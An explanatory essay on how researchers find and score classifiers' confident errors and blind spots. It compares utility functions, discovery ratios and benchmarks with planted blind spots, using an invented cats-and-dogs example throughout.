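# Measuring whether a model's blind spots have been reduced

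## Confident errors, blind spots and what has to be measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog" or web pages into "hate speech" and "harmless". Most classifiers also return a confidence with each label, a number between 0 and 1 that should match the chance that the label is right. A confident error is a wrong label with a high confidence, and a blind spot is a group of similar inputs on which a model makes many confident errors. Researchers search finished models for such errors and then repair the models, usually by retraining them on additional data. When they publish a repair, they tend to report the percentage by which it reduced errors. How informative that percentage is depends on how they defined an error, how they looked for errors and which ones they counted.

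Researchers call confident errors "unknown unknowns". Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), took the phrase from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, and applied it to predictive models. A "known unknown", by contrast, is an input on which the model is wrong with low confidence.

### The definition and its threshold

Suppose a model M gives an input x the label M(x) with confidence c(x), and the true label is y. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, count x as a confident error when M(x) ≠ y and c(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a confidence threshold the researcher picks. If M(x) ≠ y but c(x) < τ, the error is low-confidence. When a search alters inputs to provoke errors, Lippmann and colleagues also require that the alteration leave the true label unchanged.

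The definition does not fix τ. Several classifier studies use 0.65, which is not very high, since a two-class classifier reports the larger of two probabilities, which is never below 0.5. Chen (2024), in *Blind Spot Illumination in LLMs through Data Valuation and Synthetic Sample Generation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adopted 0.65 from earlier work and noted that the earlier work gave no reason for it. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) uses 0.8. The choice of τ greatly affects the number of confident errors counted. When Chen tested a film-review classifier on reviews with automatically generated misspellings, it made 10,024 confident errors at a threshold of 0.65 and 3,503 at 0.9.

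### A running example

An invented example will make this concrete. Its colours come from Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. Developers train a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. They test it on 1,000 new pictures, and it returns a confidence of 0.90 for every one. Of these, 900 are of the familiar sort, and all their labels are right. The remaining 100 are 80 white dogs, which the classifier labels as cats, and 20 black cats, which it labels as dogs. (Real confidence scores vary from picture to picture; the constant 0.90 just keeps the arithmetic easy.)

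At a threshold of 0.65 or 0.8, this model makes 100 confident errors, in two blind spots of unequal size. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduces the count to zero without changing the model. The count also depends on which mistakes matter to the user. Lakkaraju and colleagues search only among inputs that the model assigns to one "critical class", where a false label is harmful. The example contains 80 such errors if the critical class is "cat" and 20 if it is "dog".

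Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object to counting errors above a confidence threshold. A model that reports 0.65 should be wrong about 35% of the time, so a search that finds such errors may show only that the model's confidence is accurate. This objection holds when errors are spread evenly over the inputs, but not when they are concentrated in one group. In the running example, 100 errors in 1,000 match the stated confidence of 0.90, yet the model mislabels every picture of a white dog at that same confidence. Maurer and Bennette's own method allows for this. It looks for overconfidence, the gap between the stated confidence and the actual rate of correct labels, and estimates that rate from an input's features as well as its confidence.

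### One phrase, several meanings

Different papers use the same terms to mean different things. *Unknown Examples & Machine Learning Model Generalization* (2018) defines unknown unknowns as the examples in the test set T that are missing from the training set S, so U = T − S. This definition doesn't depend on how confident the model is or whether it is wrong. If none of the 1,000 pictures in the running example occurs in the training data, all of them are unknown unknowns by this definition, including the 900 that the model labels correctly. Reducing the number of unknown unknowns in this sense is therefore quite different from removing confident errors.

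Other usages differ less. Chen notes that some authors treat "blind spot" and "unknown unknown" as synonyms, which erases the difference between a single error and a region full of them. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) points out that Thomas Dietterich used "unknown unknown" for errors that arise from aspects of the world a system does not model. The Google Research post *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) uses the term "weak spots" and includes low-confidence cases among them. A related literature studies "error slices", which are groups of inputs on which a model performs badly, regardless of its confidence.

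### Why confident errors escape review

Organisations that have people review a classifier's output usually ask them to check the uncertain cases. Aroyo and Paritosh describe a person verifying the label only when the model is uncertain whether a photo shows a cat. If the developers in the running example send every picture with confidence below 0.80 to a reviewer, the reviewer gets none and all 100 errors go through. In Chen's medical example, a doctor trusts a wrong diagnosis because it came with high confidence, and the patient is not examined further.

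Active learning, the standard technique for choosing which inputs people should label next, has the same gap. Most variants pick the inputs on which the model is least certain, which by definition exclude confident errors.

Ordinary use does not always reveal the errors either. A credit-card customer complains about a fraudulent charge, but no one may ever notice a page of hate speech that a filter has passed as harmless. Attenberg and colleagues calculated that if fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, an inspector checking at random has to read about 20,000 pages to find a single miss.

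Asking a modern language model the same question again may not reveal an error, because the model can repeat the same wrong answer. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about documents that give familiar words a special meaning. For example, a contract may use "Trademarks" to mean only the names in one exhibit, and a model that reads a clause without that definition gives the word its everyday meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 229 of 761 questions about invented vocabularies, and on 93 of those it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. On the redefined common words, its stated confidence didn't help identify errors either. When one wrong and one right answer were drawn at random, the wrong one had the lower confidence about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

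Okutomi tested whether a model's confident errors are internally fragile. GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, answered 532 yes-or-no factual questions and was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8 on 21% of them. If such errors were fragile, a small disturbance of the input should change the model's internal state more on those questions than on questions it answered correctly with the same confidence. Okutomi found no clear difference, so the result does not support the idea that confident errors are fragile. The test is indirect, however, because he measured the effects of the disturbances in three smaller open models and not in GPT-4.1 mini itself.

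### Why they cluster

In the example, colour separates the two classes perfectly in the training data, so the classifier can label every training example correctly by colour alone and ignore noses and whiskers. This shortcut causes no errors until the classifier is given white dogs, and then it fails on nearly every one for the same reason. Lakkaraju and colleagues trace confident errors to this kind of mismatch between training data and later inputs. The people who collected the data may have left something out, or the world or the task may have changed since. Bansal and Weld add that a classifier can also be too simple to represent the distinction it needs.

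Maurer and Bennette studied real versions of both situations. In one, a network was trained to tell cats from dogs on 12,500 images that included no black cats, then tested on a set that included them. In the other, a classifier was trained to tell positive from negative reviews on 50,000 electronics reviews, then tested on book reviews. Both models were most overconfident in the upper range of confidence, where errors do the most harm. Two other text classifiers, whose training sets lacked part of one class, were most overconfident at relatively low confidence, so biased training data do not always cause the greatest overconfidence in the upper range.

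Attenberg and colleagues provided early evidence that the errors form groups. They trained a second model only on errors that people had found in a hate-speech filter and an adult-content filter, to see whether the errors had a learnable pattern. They concluded that the errors were coherent areas the original filters had missed, rather than isolated mistakes. Wu and Xiao's results also fit this. DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 44% of questions about redefined common words, compared with 15% of those about words in their usual meaning.

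Clustering makes a search feasible because finding one error helps locate others nearby. But clustering is an assumption, and Lakkaraju and colleagues say that if the available features do not distinguish the problem inputs from the rest, no algorithm will do better than blind search.

### Ways of searching

People can invent or find inputs that defeat the model, as the paid workers of Attenberg and colleagues did when they submitted web addresses and earned up to 50 cents for each one the model got wrong. Algorithms can choose which items of a fixed pool a person should label, and adjust the choice after each answer, as in the work of Lakkaraju and colleagues and of Bansal and Weld. Software can swap words or letters in an input until the model's label changes, which is how Lippmann and colleagues obtained many of their errors. Clustering methods such as those in *Error Slice Discovery via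 Manifold Compactness* (2025) and *CB-SLICE* (2026) can sort the model's known errors into groups of similar items when true labels already exist. These approaches can also be combined. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, an algorithm derives rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and crowd workers use the rules as a starting point.

These procedures draw their errors from different sources. Chen's film-review classifier labelled 92.2% of the unaltered reviews correctly, so it made fewer than 2,000 errors of any confidence on a test set of 25,000. Software produced the 10,024 confident errors by searching for misspellings that would cause them. That number is therefore of rather little use for predicting how the model will do on the reviews people actually write (its deployment distribution).

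### Three questions that need separate answers

Suppose someone searches the 1,000 pictures with a query budget of 50, meaning that a person will supply true labels for at most 50 of them. Researchers call this person, or any other source of true labels, the oracle. The search finds 40 white dogs and no black cats. The developers add correctly labelled white dogs to the training data and retrain the model. The new model gets all 80 white dogs right, and nothing else changes.

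The search did very well by yield, exposing 40 errors with 50 labels, where 50 random picks would have exposed five on average. Its coverage is worse, because the discovered set (the errors this search has found) contains 40 of the 100 errors and represents only one of the two blind spots.

The repair removed every error in the discovered set, as well as the errors on 40 white dogs that the search never reached. An outsider with all 1,000 labels would count 20 confident errors, down from 100.

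Twenty errors remain that nobody has found, but we know this only because the example is invented. The developers can't tell from their 50 labels whether 20 errors remain or none. Even a purely random check of 50 pictures would have had a more than one in three chance of containing no black cat.

The developers could truthfully report that they had removed 100% of the errors they found or, with the full labels, that they had reduced errors by 80%. Neither figure would be useful to the owner of a black cat. Lippmann and colleagues note that retraining on relabelled errors can only address blind spots in data someone has already seen. They also concede that in their main experiments, where the true blind spots are unknown, a falling error count is only indirect evidence that any blind spot has gone.

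### No agreed measure

Chen searched earlier studies for a measure to adopt and reported that the literature "lacks a consistent standard for measuring the mitigation or coverage of blind spots". Lakkaraju and colleagues had tracked the cost of a search and the number of queries it needed; Lippmann and colleagues had counted confident errors after altering the inputs. Chen found the count alone insufficient because it also falls when a model merely becomes less confident about everything, as happened in one of the thesis's experiments. Chen therefore reported the number of confident errors alongside accuracy before and after the alterations, average confidence, and a curve that plots confidence against the actual share of correct answers.

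This is one master's thesis, and its survey ends in spring 2024, but *HiBug2* (2025) reached much the same conclusion about error slices. It found no standardised evaluation process, and it reported that studies often built their own datasets and made limited comparisons. It also said that error slices have no ground truth to check against, although the public collection dcbench does offer 886 trained models with labelled error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* uses dcbench to compare four methods. The collection provides a common test of how well methods find errors, but it does not measure whether a repair removed them.

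## Scoring the search for confident errors

A collection such as dcbench can test a search because its compilers already know where the errors are. Someone who searches a model in use has only a pool of unlabelled inputs, a query budget and whatever errors the queries expose, and needs a rule for judging the result. According to *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020), researchers usually define a utility function, a formula that puts a value on a search's results, and then develop a search that maximises it. Nearly every new search therefore came with a new score, and the scores are based on different ideas of what makes a search good.

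Two invented searches of the 1,000 pictures, each with 50 queries, show the disagreement. The user cares about both kinds of mistake. Search A labels 50 white dogs, so every query exposes an error, but all the errors lie in one blind spot. Search B labels 20 white dogs, 10 black cats and 20 familiar pictures that the model got right, so it exposes 30 errors across both blind spots.

### Payments in Beat the Machine

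Attenberg and colleagues needed a scoring formula because they used it to pay people. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online job market, received 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus a bonus for each page that the model misclassified, once other people had checked the page. At first the bonus was the same for every error, which led workers to submit the wrong kind. Offensive pages are rare, so it was much easier to find harmless pages that the filter flagged than offensive pages that it let through. Some workers submitted random addresses and insisted that the model was wrong.

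The researchers then set separate tasks for the two kinds of error and tied the bonus to the model's confidence. An error at 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one at 75% earned proportionally less. Workers also got a small bonus for pages that the model labelled correctly but with low confidence. At 45 cents per error, workers would earn $22.50 in bonuses for Search A and $13.50 for Search B. They would earn as much for the fiftieth white dog as for the first, because the bonus doesn't depend on how similar the errors are.

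To see whether the game worked, Attenberg and colleagues compared it with a standard check. They divided the confidence range into equal bins, drew the same number of pages from each bin and had people label them. The adult-content filter had misclassified 16% of these pages, and the hate-speech filter 9%. Among the pages that workers submitted in the game, the figures were more than 25% and 27%.

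These percentages are errors found per item checked, the simplest score for a search. Attenberg and colleagues pointed out that this score is easy to inflate. They could have raised the figures for the standard check by drawing more pages on which the model was unsure, but the extra errors would have been low-confidence ones. They therefore also looked at severity. The model was 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found, while most errors from the standard check were close to its decision boundary.

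The two sets of percentages also have different denominators. Workers could see the model's label before deciding whether to submit a page, so they probably left out many pages that the model labeled correctly, while the people who did the standard check had to label every page they were given.

The two procedures also found different errors. When the researchers trained a model on the pages workers found in the game, it did poorly on the pages from the standard check, and the reverse was also true. The game's higher rate is good evidence that it found errors the check had missed, but it doesn't show that the game could replace the check.

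### One point per error, minus the cost of labelling

Lakkaraju and colleagues replaced the inventive workers with an algorithm that picks items from a fixed pool and an oracle that only labels them. The pool consisted of inputs that the model had assigned to the critical class with a confidence above 0.65. Each query x earned

u(x) = 1 − γ · cost(x) if x was a confident error, and
u(x) = −γ · cost(x) if it was not.

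The cost lies between 0 and 1, and the user sets γ, also between 0 and 1, according to how much labelling costs matter. Lakkaraju and colleagues set it at 0.2. Every picture cost 1, and longer texts cost more because they took longer to read. A search's score is the sum over all its queries. Search A gets 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 40 points and Search B gets 30 − 10 = 20. Confidence above the threshold doesn't affect the score, so an error at 0.66 counts as much as one at 0.99.

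The search has two steps. It first divides the pool into partitions of inputs with similar features and model confidence. It then treats the choice of partition as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to find out which machine pays best while paying for every try. The algorithm draws one item from each partition, then favours partitions that have yielded many errors or that it has rarely tried.

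Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the first step by itself, using partition entropy. This is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the partitions, where p is the share of all confident errors that lies in a given partition. It is zero when one partition holds every error and highest when the errors are spread evenly. Suppose an algorithm sorts the running example perfectly into black dogs, white cats, brown cats, white dogs and black cats. White dogs then account for 80% of the errors and black cats for 20%, so the entropy is 0.72, compared with 2.32 if the errors were spread evenly over the five groups. Low entropy is helpful because a search that finds an error in one partition is likely to find more there.

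Entropy can be misleading without a baseline, since putting the whole pool into a single partition also gives zero entropy but offers no guidance. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore compared their partitions with random ones of the same number and sizes, and found that theirs had about 32–37% lower entropy. Calculating entropy requires the true label of every input in the pool, so it can evaluate a method on a fully labeled dataset but can't guide a real search.

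They scored the second step by cumulative regret, a standard measure for bandit algorithms. Regret is the total reward of an ideal policy, which always draws from the partition with the highest expected reward, minus the reward the algorithm collected. If the ideal policy finds an error with every query, Search A has a regret of 0 and Search B a regret of 20. As long as the ideal is the same for every search, ranking searches by regret gives the same order as ranking them by points, so both measures rest on the same view of what is valuable.

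The paper's bandit had the lowest regret on three of four datasets, averaged over 100 runs with a budget of 20% of the pool. Those three contained pictures of cats and dogs, film-review sentences, and sentences that are either subjective or objective. On the fourth, Amazon reviews, an existing bandit algorithm did slightly better. The complete method also beat picking inputs at random, querying the least confident predictions, and two methods that picked the inputs least similar to the training data, even though those two could use the training data and the bandit could not.

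Bansal and Weld rejected cumulative regret as a measure for this task because, as the number of queries approaches the size of the pool, every search finds every error and ends with the same regret. Lakkaraju and colleagues queried 20% of the pool, well short of that point, so the objection doesn't invalidate their result. But an advantage measured at one budget may disappear at another. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen in a search for failures in logged runs of AI systems. With a budget of 50, adaptive searches recovered 66–86% of what a selection with full knowledge achieved, against about 24% for uniform or random selection. The gain in failures discovered per dollar was 5.0-fold at that budget but only 1.16-fold at a budget of 700.

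### Coverage utility

Bansal and Weld objected mainly to how points are awarded. A search gets the same point for another error of a known type as for the first error in a new blind spot. Five errors that show how far a blind spot extends score no more than five near-duplicates from one corner of it. A one-off error also counts as much as one in a region where inputs are common. They illustrated the problem with the first five errors that the best possible bandit policy would find in a set of cat and dog pictures. Most of these errors were pictures of mackerel tabbies near a cage.

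A bandit gets stuck like this when the blind spot is large relative to its query budget. In one of Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm drew heavily on a partition of white chihuahuas until none were left, and it also explored brown dogs. Search A never runs out of white dogs, because there are 80 of them and it has only 50 queries. Lakkaraju and colleagues also acknowledged that further errors of one type might be less valuable once engineers know about that type, and they suggested extending their score to account for this.

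Bansal and Weld proposed a score that measures how well the discovered errors represent the whole pool:

U = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, q).

The sum runs over every input x in the pool, c(x) is the model's confidence in its label for x, and the maximum picks out the discovered error q most similar to x. Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. If the search has found no errors, U is zero. The idea, which comes from work on where to place sensors, is that finding one error gives the user some information about how the model behaves on nearby inputs.

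A crude version of the running example shows the effect. Let similarity be 1 between pictures of the same animal in the same colour and 0 otherwise. Any one of the 50 white dogs found by Search A covers all 80 white dogs, so the search scores 80 × 0.90 = 72 and the other 49 finds add nothing. Search B also covers the 20 black cats and scores 90, the maximum. But a search that found only one white dog and one black cat would also score 90. In the real formula, similarity falls off gradually, so finding more errors spread across a blind spot does raise the score.

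The result depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Bansal and Weld compared texts by their words and pictures by their raw pixels, after reducing the number of dimensions. A white dog and a white cat may be close in pixels, and because the sum runs over the whole pool, finding the dog would then earn credit for "covering" white cats that the model labels correctly. A width setting determines how far the credit from one error reaches.

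Finding the set of queries with the highest possible coverage is intractable, even for someone who knows where every error is. But the formula has diminishing returns. An additional error never adds more to a set of finds than it would have added to a subset of them. For such formulas, a greedy search that is given all the errors and always takes the one that adds most will come within a constant factor of the best possible score. Bansal and Weld used the result of this search as their upper bound. Their practical search is also greedy, but it has to estimate the chance that an input is an error, starting from the model's confidence and updating the estimate for each cluster of inputs as labels come in.

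The abstract says that this search "achieves within 60.9% utility" of the bound, meaning that it reached 60.9% of the bound on average across four datasets. The results ranged from 48.3% on the pictures to 73.5% on the Amazon reviews. The bound isn't strictly an upper limit, since the all-knowing search is greedy and a better set of queries may exist.

The search improved coverage utility by between 24% and 46% over the bandit. Bansal and Weld said the bandit's poor performance was expected because Lakkaraju and colleagues had designed it for a different objective. The comparison therefore shows that a search designed for coverage can achieve it, but not which search a user should choose. Bansal and Weld said that choice depends on the user's purpose. They had in mind someone who wants to understand the limits of a model supplied by another company, and they thought active learning was probably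 more appropriate for improving a classifier directly.

Even the datasets that seem to be shared differ between papers. Lakkaraju and colleagues had not released their data or code, so Bansal and Weld rebuilt both. In the original picture experiment, the training data contained only black dogs and only cats that were not black, and the critical class was "cat". In the rebuilt version, the training data left out only black cats, and the critical class was "dog". The search therefore looks for dogs misclassified as cats in the original and cats misclassified as dogs in the rebuilt version.

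### Maurer and Bennette's objections

Maurer and Bennette's objection to counting errors above a threshold applies to these scores too. If a model is well calibrated, its confidence matches its actual rate of correct labels, and the expected number of errors is the sum of 1 − c(x) over the queried items. A hundred queries just above a threshold of 0.65 should expose about 35 errors, and a hundred at 0.95 about five. A score of one point per error awards about 35 points in the first case, even though the model is wrong no more often than its confidence implied. It also gives the searcher a reason to stay close to the threshold, the loophole that Attenberg and colleagues had noticed in their own error rates.

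The objection is limited because confidence can be right on average but badly wrong for one group, as with the white dogs. A count of errors therefore needs to be compared with the number expected for the same items.

Maurer and Bennette objected to coverage utility because of an experiment. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each of Bansal and Weld's four datasets and gave every search 100 queries. On all four datasets, querying the least confident items in the pool achieved higher coverage utility than the search Bansal and Weld had built to maximise it. Maurer and Bennette attributed this to the formula, which uses the model's confidence on inputs near a discovered error rather than on the error itself. A low-confidence error, which is easier to find, therefore gets full credit if it lies near inputs on which the model is very confident. In another version of the paper,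 they also examined which items the searches had queried and found that the least-confident rule had exposed more errors. A search can thus still score higher by finding more errors, although coverage utility was meant to avoid rewarding quantity.

This contradicts Bansal and Weld's results, in which their search beat the least-confident rule on all four datasets. Maurer and Bennette don't explain the discrepancy. They used smaller pools, processed the features differently and describe a different network for the pictures, and any of these differences might explain it. Until someone reconciles the two experiments, it is safer to conclude that the ranking depends on the set-up than that the coverage search fails at the task it was designed for.

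Their alternative borrows from the problem of where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby:

W = Σ log(1 / (1 − c(q))) − average distance from the inputs in the pool to the nearest discovered error.

Here the sum runs over the discovered errors q. If a confidence of 0.90 is accurate, a person has to check ten such items on average to find one error, and at 0.99 a hundred. The reward for an error is the logarithm of that number, about 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65, 2.3 at 0.90 and 4.6 at 0.99. Maurer and Bennette took the logarithm so that the search would not use up a limited budget on extremely rare errors. The formula needs no threshold τ, but the reward is infinite for an error at 100% confidence, and a quarter of the errors that workers found in Beat the Machine had that confidence. A user would have to cap the confidence below 100%.

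The distance term is supposed to spread the search out, but it has little effect on the score once a search has found many errors. Search A collects 50 × 2.3 = 115 in rewards and Search B collects 69. If the features are scaled so that no two pictures are more than 1 apart, the distance term can never exceed 1, so A still scores much higher. Maurer and Bennette mention that users could weight the two parts separately, but in this example the distance term would need a weight of more than 46 before B could score higher.

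Maurer and Bennette's search did not always get the best result on their own score either. The least-confident rule did better on the subjective and objective sentences (Pang04) and, in one version of the paper, on the film-review sentences (Pang05). They reply that the models were most overconfident just above the threshold on those datasets, so it was right to start there. This is reasonable, though Bansal and Weld could say something similar about a dataset on which low-confidence errors happen to cover the pool well.

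### The standardized discovery ratio

Maurer and Bennette considered it "fundamentally unfair" to judge one search by the utility function of another. To compare them they introduced the standardized discovery ratio:

SDR = number of errors found / Σ (1 − c(x)),

where the sum runs over all the queried items, whether or not they turned out to be errors. They adapted it from the standardised mortality ratio, which compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number that doctors would expect from the patients' initial risk. A ratio of 3 means that the search found three times as many errors as the model's confidence implied.

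The ratio of errors found to errors expected accounts for the mistakes that even a well-calibrated model makes at high confidence. If the model's confidence is accurate for every kind of input that the search can tell apart, the ratio will be about 1 on average, however the search picks its items. The ratio is noisy when the search makes few queries. Fifty queries at a confidence of 0.90 should produce five errors on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so a ratio anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4 could easily be due to chance.

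On Pang04 and Pang05, the bandit, the coverage search, the least-confident rule and Maurer and Bennette's search had similar ratios. On the Amazon reviews and the pictures (Kaggle13), where the models were most overconfident at confidence levels well above the threshold, Maurer and Bennette's search typically had the highest ratio. Its median ratio on Kaggle13 was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and the least-confident rule. The coverage search's median was therefore about a third higher than those of the bandit and the least-confident rule, on a measure that neither Bansal and Weld nor Lakkaraju and colleagues had chosen.

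That makes the ratio more useful than any of the utility functions for comparing searches, but it isn't neutral, because it measures overconfidence, which Maurer and Bennette's search was designed to find and the other searches were not. It also reflects very little of how many errors a search finds. A search that uses 50 queries on items with a confidence of 0.99 and finds five errors has a ratio of 5 / 0.5 = 10. Search A, with 50 errors, also has a ratio of 50 / 5 = 10. A cannot score higher, because 10 is the limit at a confidence of 0.90. The limit is about 2.9 at 0.65 and 100 at 0.99.

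The ratio also changes when someone rescales the confidences, even if every label stays the same. If the model in the running example reported 0.95 on every picture instead of 0.90, Search A's ratio would double to 20. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one search finds 10 errors in 50 items at a confidence of 0.80, and another finds six in 50 items at 0.90. Their ratios are 1.0 and 1.2. Now adjust the model so that it reports 0.86 in place of 0.80 and 0.88 in place of 0.90. The items keep their order of confidence and the errors are the same, but the ratios become 1.43 and 1.0. A comparison between searches is therefore only meaningful if both used the same model with the same confidence scores. (Whether those scores are any good is a matter for calibration measures such as expected calibration error.)

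Finally, the ratio doesn't account for duplicates. Search B's ratio is 30 / 5 = 6, well below A's 10, although only B found the black cats. A also found more errors, but B's errors cover more blind spots. A team that wants as many mislabelled examples as possible of a problem it already suspects might prefer A. But if the team wants to know what kinds of pictures the model can't handle, A's results show only one of the two.

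### When people can write new inputs

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) returned to scoring one point per error, a year after Bansal and Weld had criticised that method. They tested the combination of algorithm and crowd workers that *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* also describes. A worker sees an item together with a rule that approximates the model's behaviour, for example that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. If the item is already a confident error, the worker reports it. If not, the worker tries to rewrite it so that its true label changes while the rule still applies, or rejects it if they can't. A query scores 1 if it leads to a confident error and 0 otherwise, minus a fixed penalty for whichever of the three actions the worker took.

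The method's total score was higher than that of Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on Amazon food reviews and 68.5% on a mix of spam and ordinary text messages. These percentages compare points after deductions for queries, and can differ greatly from the percentage difference in errors found. Suppose one search finds 30 errors with 50 queries and another finds 20 with the same number, an advantage of 50%. If each error earns 1 point and each query deducts 0.1, the scores are 25 and 15, an advantage of 67%. With a deduction of 0.3 per query, the scores are 15 and 5, an advantage of 200%.

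The bandit could only pick reviews from the pool, so it could never find more errors than the pool contained, while the workers could create new ones by rewriting reviews. Vandenhof and Law report that the pool and the workers' rewrites each supplied a substantial share of the discoveries. Because a rewritten review earns the same point as one a customer posted, the score doesn't measure how often the model will make such errors in use.

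In further comparisons, choosing the next rule with a bandit algorithm made no large difference over choosing it at random. Showing workers a rule improved the results greatly on two of the three datasets, but not on the film reviews, where the rules were a poor guide to the model's confident predictions, with a precision of 60.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having people write inputs with a decent hint about what the model relies on.

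### The same disagreement with language models

Recent searches for errors in language models use scores that closely resemble the older ones, but often don't require the model to be confident. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) looks for the set of paragraphs whose questions a model answers worst on average, within a budget such as a total price for tokens (the pieces into which models divide text) or a number of calls to the model. The method rephrases each question several times so that a wrong answer caused by one wording doesn't count as a gap in knowledge. Because cost is a limit instead of being subtracted from the score, the user doesn't have to decide how many errors a dollar is worth. But the average error can be high even if the search found only one bad paragraph, so the number of paragraphs should be reported too.

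*ProbeLLM* (2026) reports both the error rate and the number of clusters that the discovered failures form. The two were strongly correlated across the tested models (r = 0.864), which the paper treats as evidence that the cluster count is a meaningful sign of diversity. The correlation could equally mean that the cluster count adds little information, since a search that finds more failures has more to cluster. A fairer test of diversity would compare cluster counts for equal numbers of failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* is more cautious about its own score and warns that finding more failures need not mean finding more diverse, severe or representative ones.

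*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with prompts that caused no failure in a few runs and chooses which of them to run many more times. It reports lift, the share of the chosen prompts that eventually fail divided by the share that fail among all the prompts it could have chosen. Lift avoids one weakness of the standardized discovery ratio because it doesn't depend on the model's reported confidence. In the running example, 10% of the pool are errors, so Search A has a lift of 100% / 10% = 10 and Search B has a lift of 60% / 10% = 6. These match the discovery ratios only because the model's average confidence happens to be accurate. If the model reported 0.95 on every picture, the discovery ratios would double and the lifts would stay the same.

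Lift still favours Search A. So does the other main measure in that study, recall at a fixed budget, which is the share of all the failures that the search found (50% for A and 30% for B). Unlike the error count and the discovery ratio, lift and recall both require the number of errors in the whole pool, including those the search missed.

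## Testing a search on blind spots planted on purpose

Lift and recall require the total number of errors, which nobody has for a model in ordinary use. Labelling a large test set would supply that number, but it would not show how the errors divide into blind spots. A thousand pictures of cats and dogs contain more groups than anyone could check, such as dogs indoors or cats beside a window. Some researchers therefore plant the blind spots themselves. They train a model to fail on a group of inputs chosen in advance, run a search on the model, and see whether the search returns that group.

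Most of the searches they test this way start from a dataset that already has true labels, so the searches have no query budget. In these tests, a blind spot is any group that a person can describe and on which the model does much worse than elsewhere, however confident the model is.

### Domino and its 1,235 test cases

Early evaluations of these searches relied on people's impressions of the groups, on purely artificial data or on a handful of tasks. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case contains a dataset, a model and at least one labelled group on which the model does worse. In some cases, they made one kind of input rare in the training data. In others, they made a class occur together with an irrelevant feature, so that the model could rely on the feature. Real models for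 detecting collapsed lungs have relied in a similar way on the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. In the remaining cases, they gave one kind of input a higher share of wrong training labels.

A trained model can have weaknesses besides the planted one, and the test would count finding one of those as a failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models by drawing predictions at random, with more errors in the planted group and the remaining errors scattered over everything else.

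The Domino paper scored searches by precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked inputs in a returned group that belong to the planted group. Its search method, also called Domino, represents each input with numbers from a model trained to match inputs with text (CLIP, for photographs), then clusters inputs that are alike in content, true label and predicted label. Domino identified 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

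On photographs with rare groups or wrong training labels, Domino's clustering step had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method. But where the model relied on an irrelevant feature, a baseline that sorted inputs only by true and predicted label did better than Domino. That baseline would also solve the running example perfectly, since every dog mistaken for a cat is white and every cat mistaken for a dog is black.

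Precision-at-10 doesn't measure how much of a blind spot a search has found. A group whose top ten items are all white dogs scores 1.0, whether it contains only those ten white dogs or all 80.

### How SpotCheck plants a blind spot

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presents SpotCheck, a test that measures how much of each blind spot a search finds and how many of the groups it reports are false alarms. Counting false alarms requires a complete list of the model's blind spots, and a model trained on photographs may always have some that nobody planted. SpotCheck therefore uses pictures drawn by a program.

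Each picture has a background and can contain squares, rectangles, circles and text, which vary in size, colour and texture. For each dataset, the program varies six to eight features at random and keeps the others fixed. The model, a small image network called ResNet-18, classifies pictures by whether they contain a square.

Plumb and colleagues trained 100 models, each with one to three planted blind spots. Each blind spot is a list of five to seven feature values, such as a speckled background with a striped orange square and some text. They mislabeled every training picture that matched the list, so the model learned to get those pictures wrong, and they kept the test labels correct. They confirmed that each model was right on about 99% of the pictures outside its blind spots and on almost none inside them, which makes an unplanned blind spot unlikely.

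They also had to avoid blind spots with more than one correct description. Suppose a model fails on every picture that contains a circle or a striped square. A search could report "circles" and "striped squares without circles", or "striped squares" and "circles without striped squares". Both pairs cover the same errors, but a score based on one pair would penalise a search for returning the other.

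### Precision, recall and the two discovery rates

Let B be a planted blind spot and G a group that the search returns, both of them sets of pictures. The first measure is

precision of G for B = |G ∩ B| / |G|.

If the precision is at least λp, the group belongs to the blind spot. The second measure is

recall of B = |(union of all groups that belong to B) ∩ B| / |B|.

If the recall is at least λr, the search has covered the blind spot. Two rates then summarise the result for a whole model:

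discovery rate = blind spots covered / blind spots planted,
false discovery rate = groups that belong to no blind spot / groups returned.

For the generated pictures, Plumb and colleagues set both λp and λr at 0.8.

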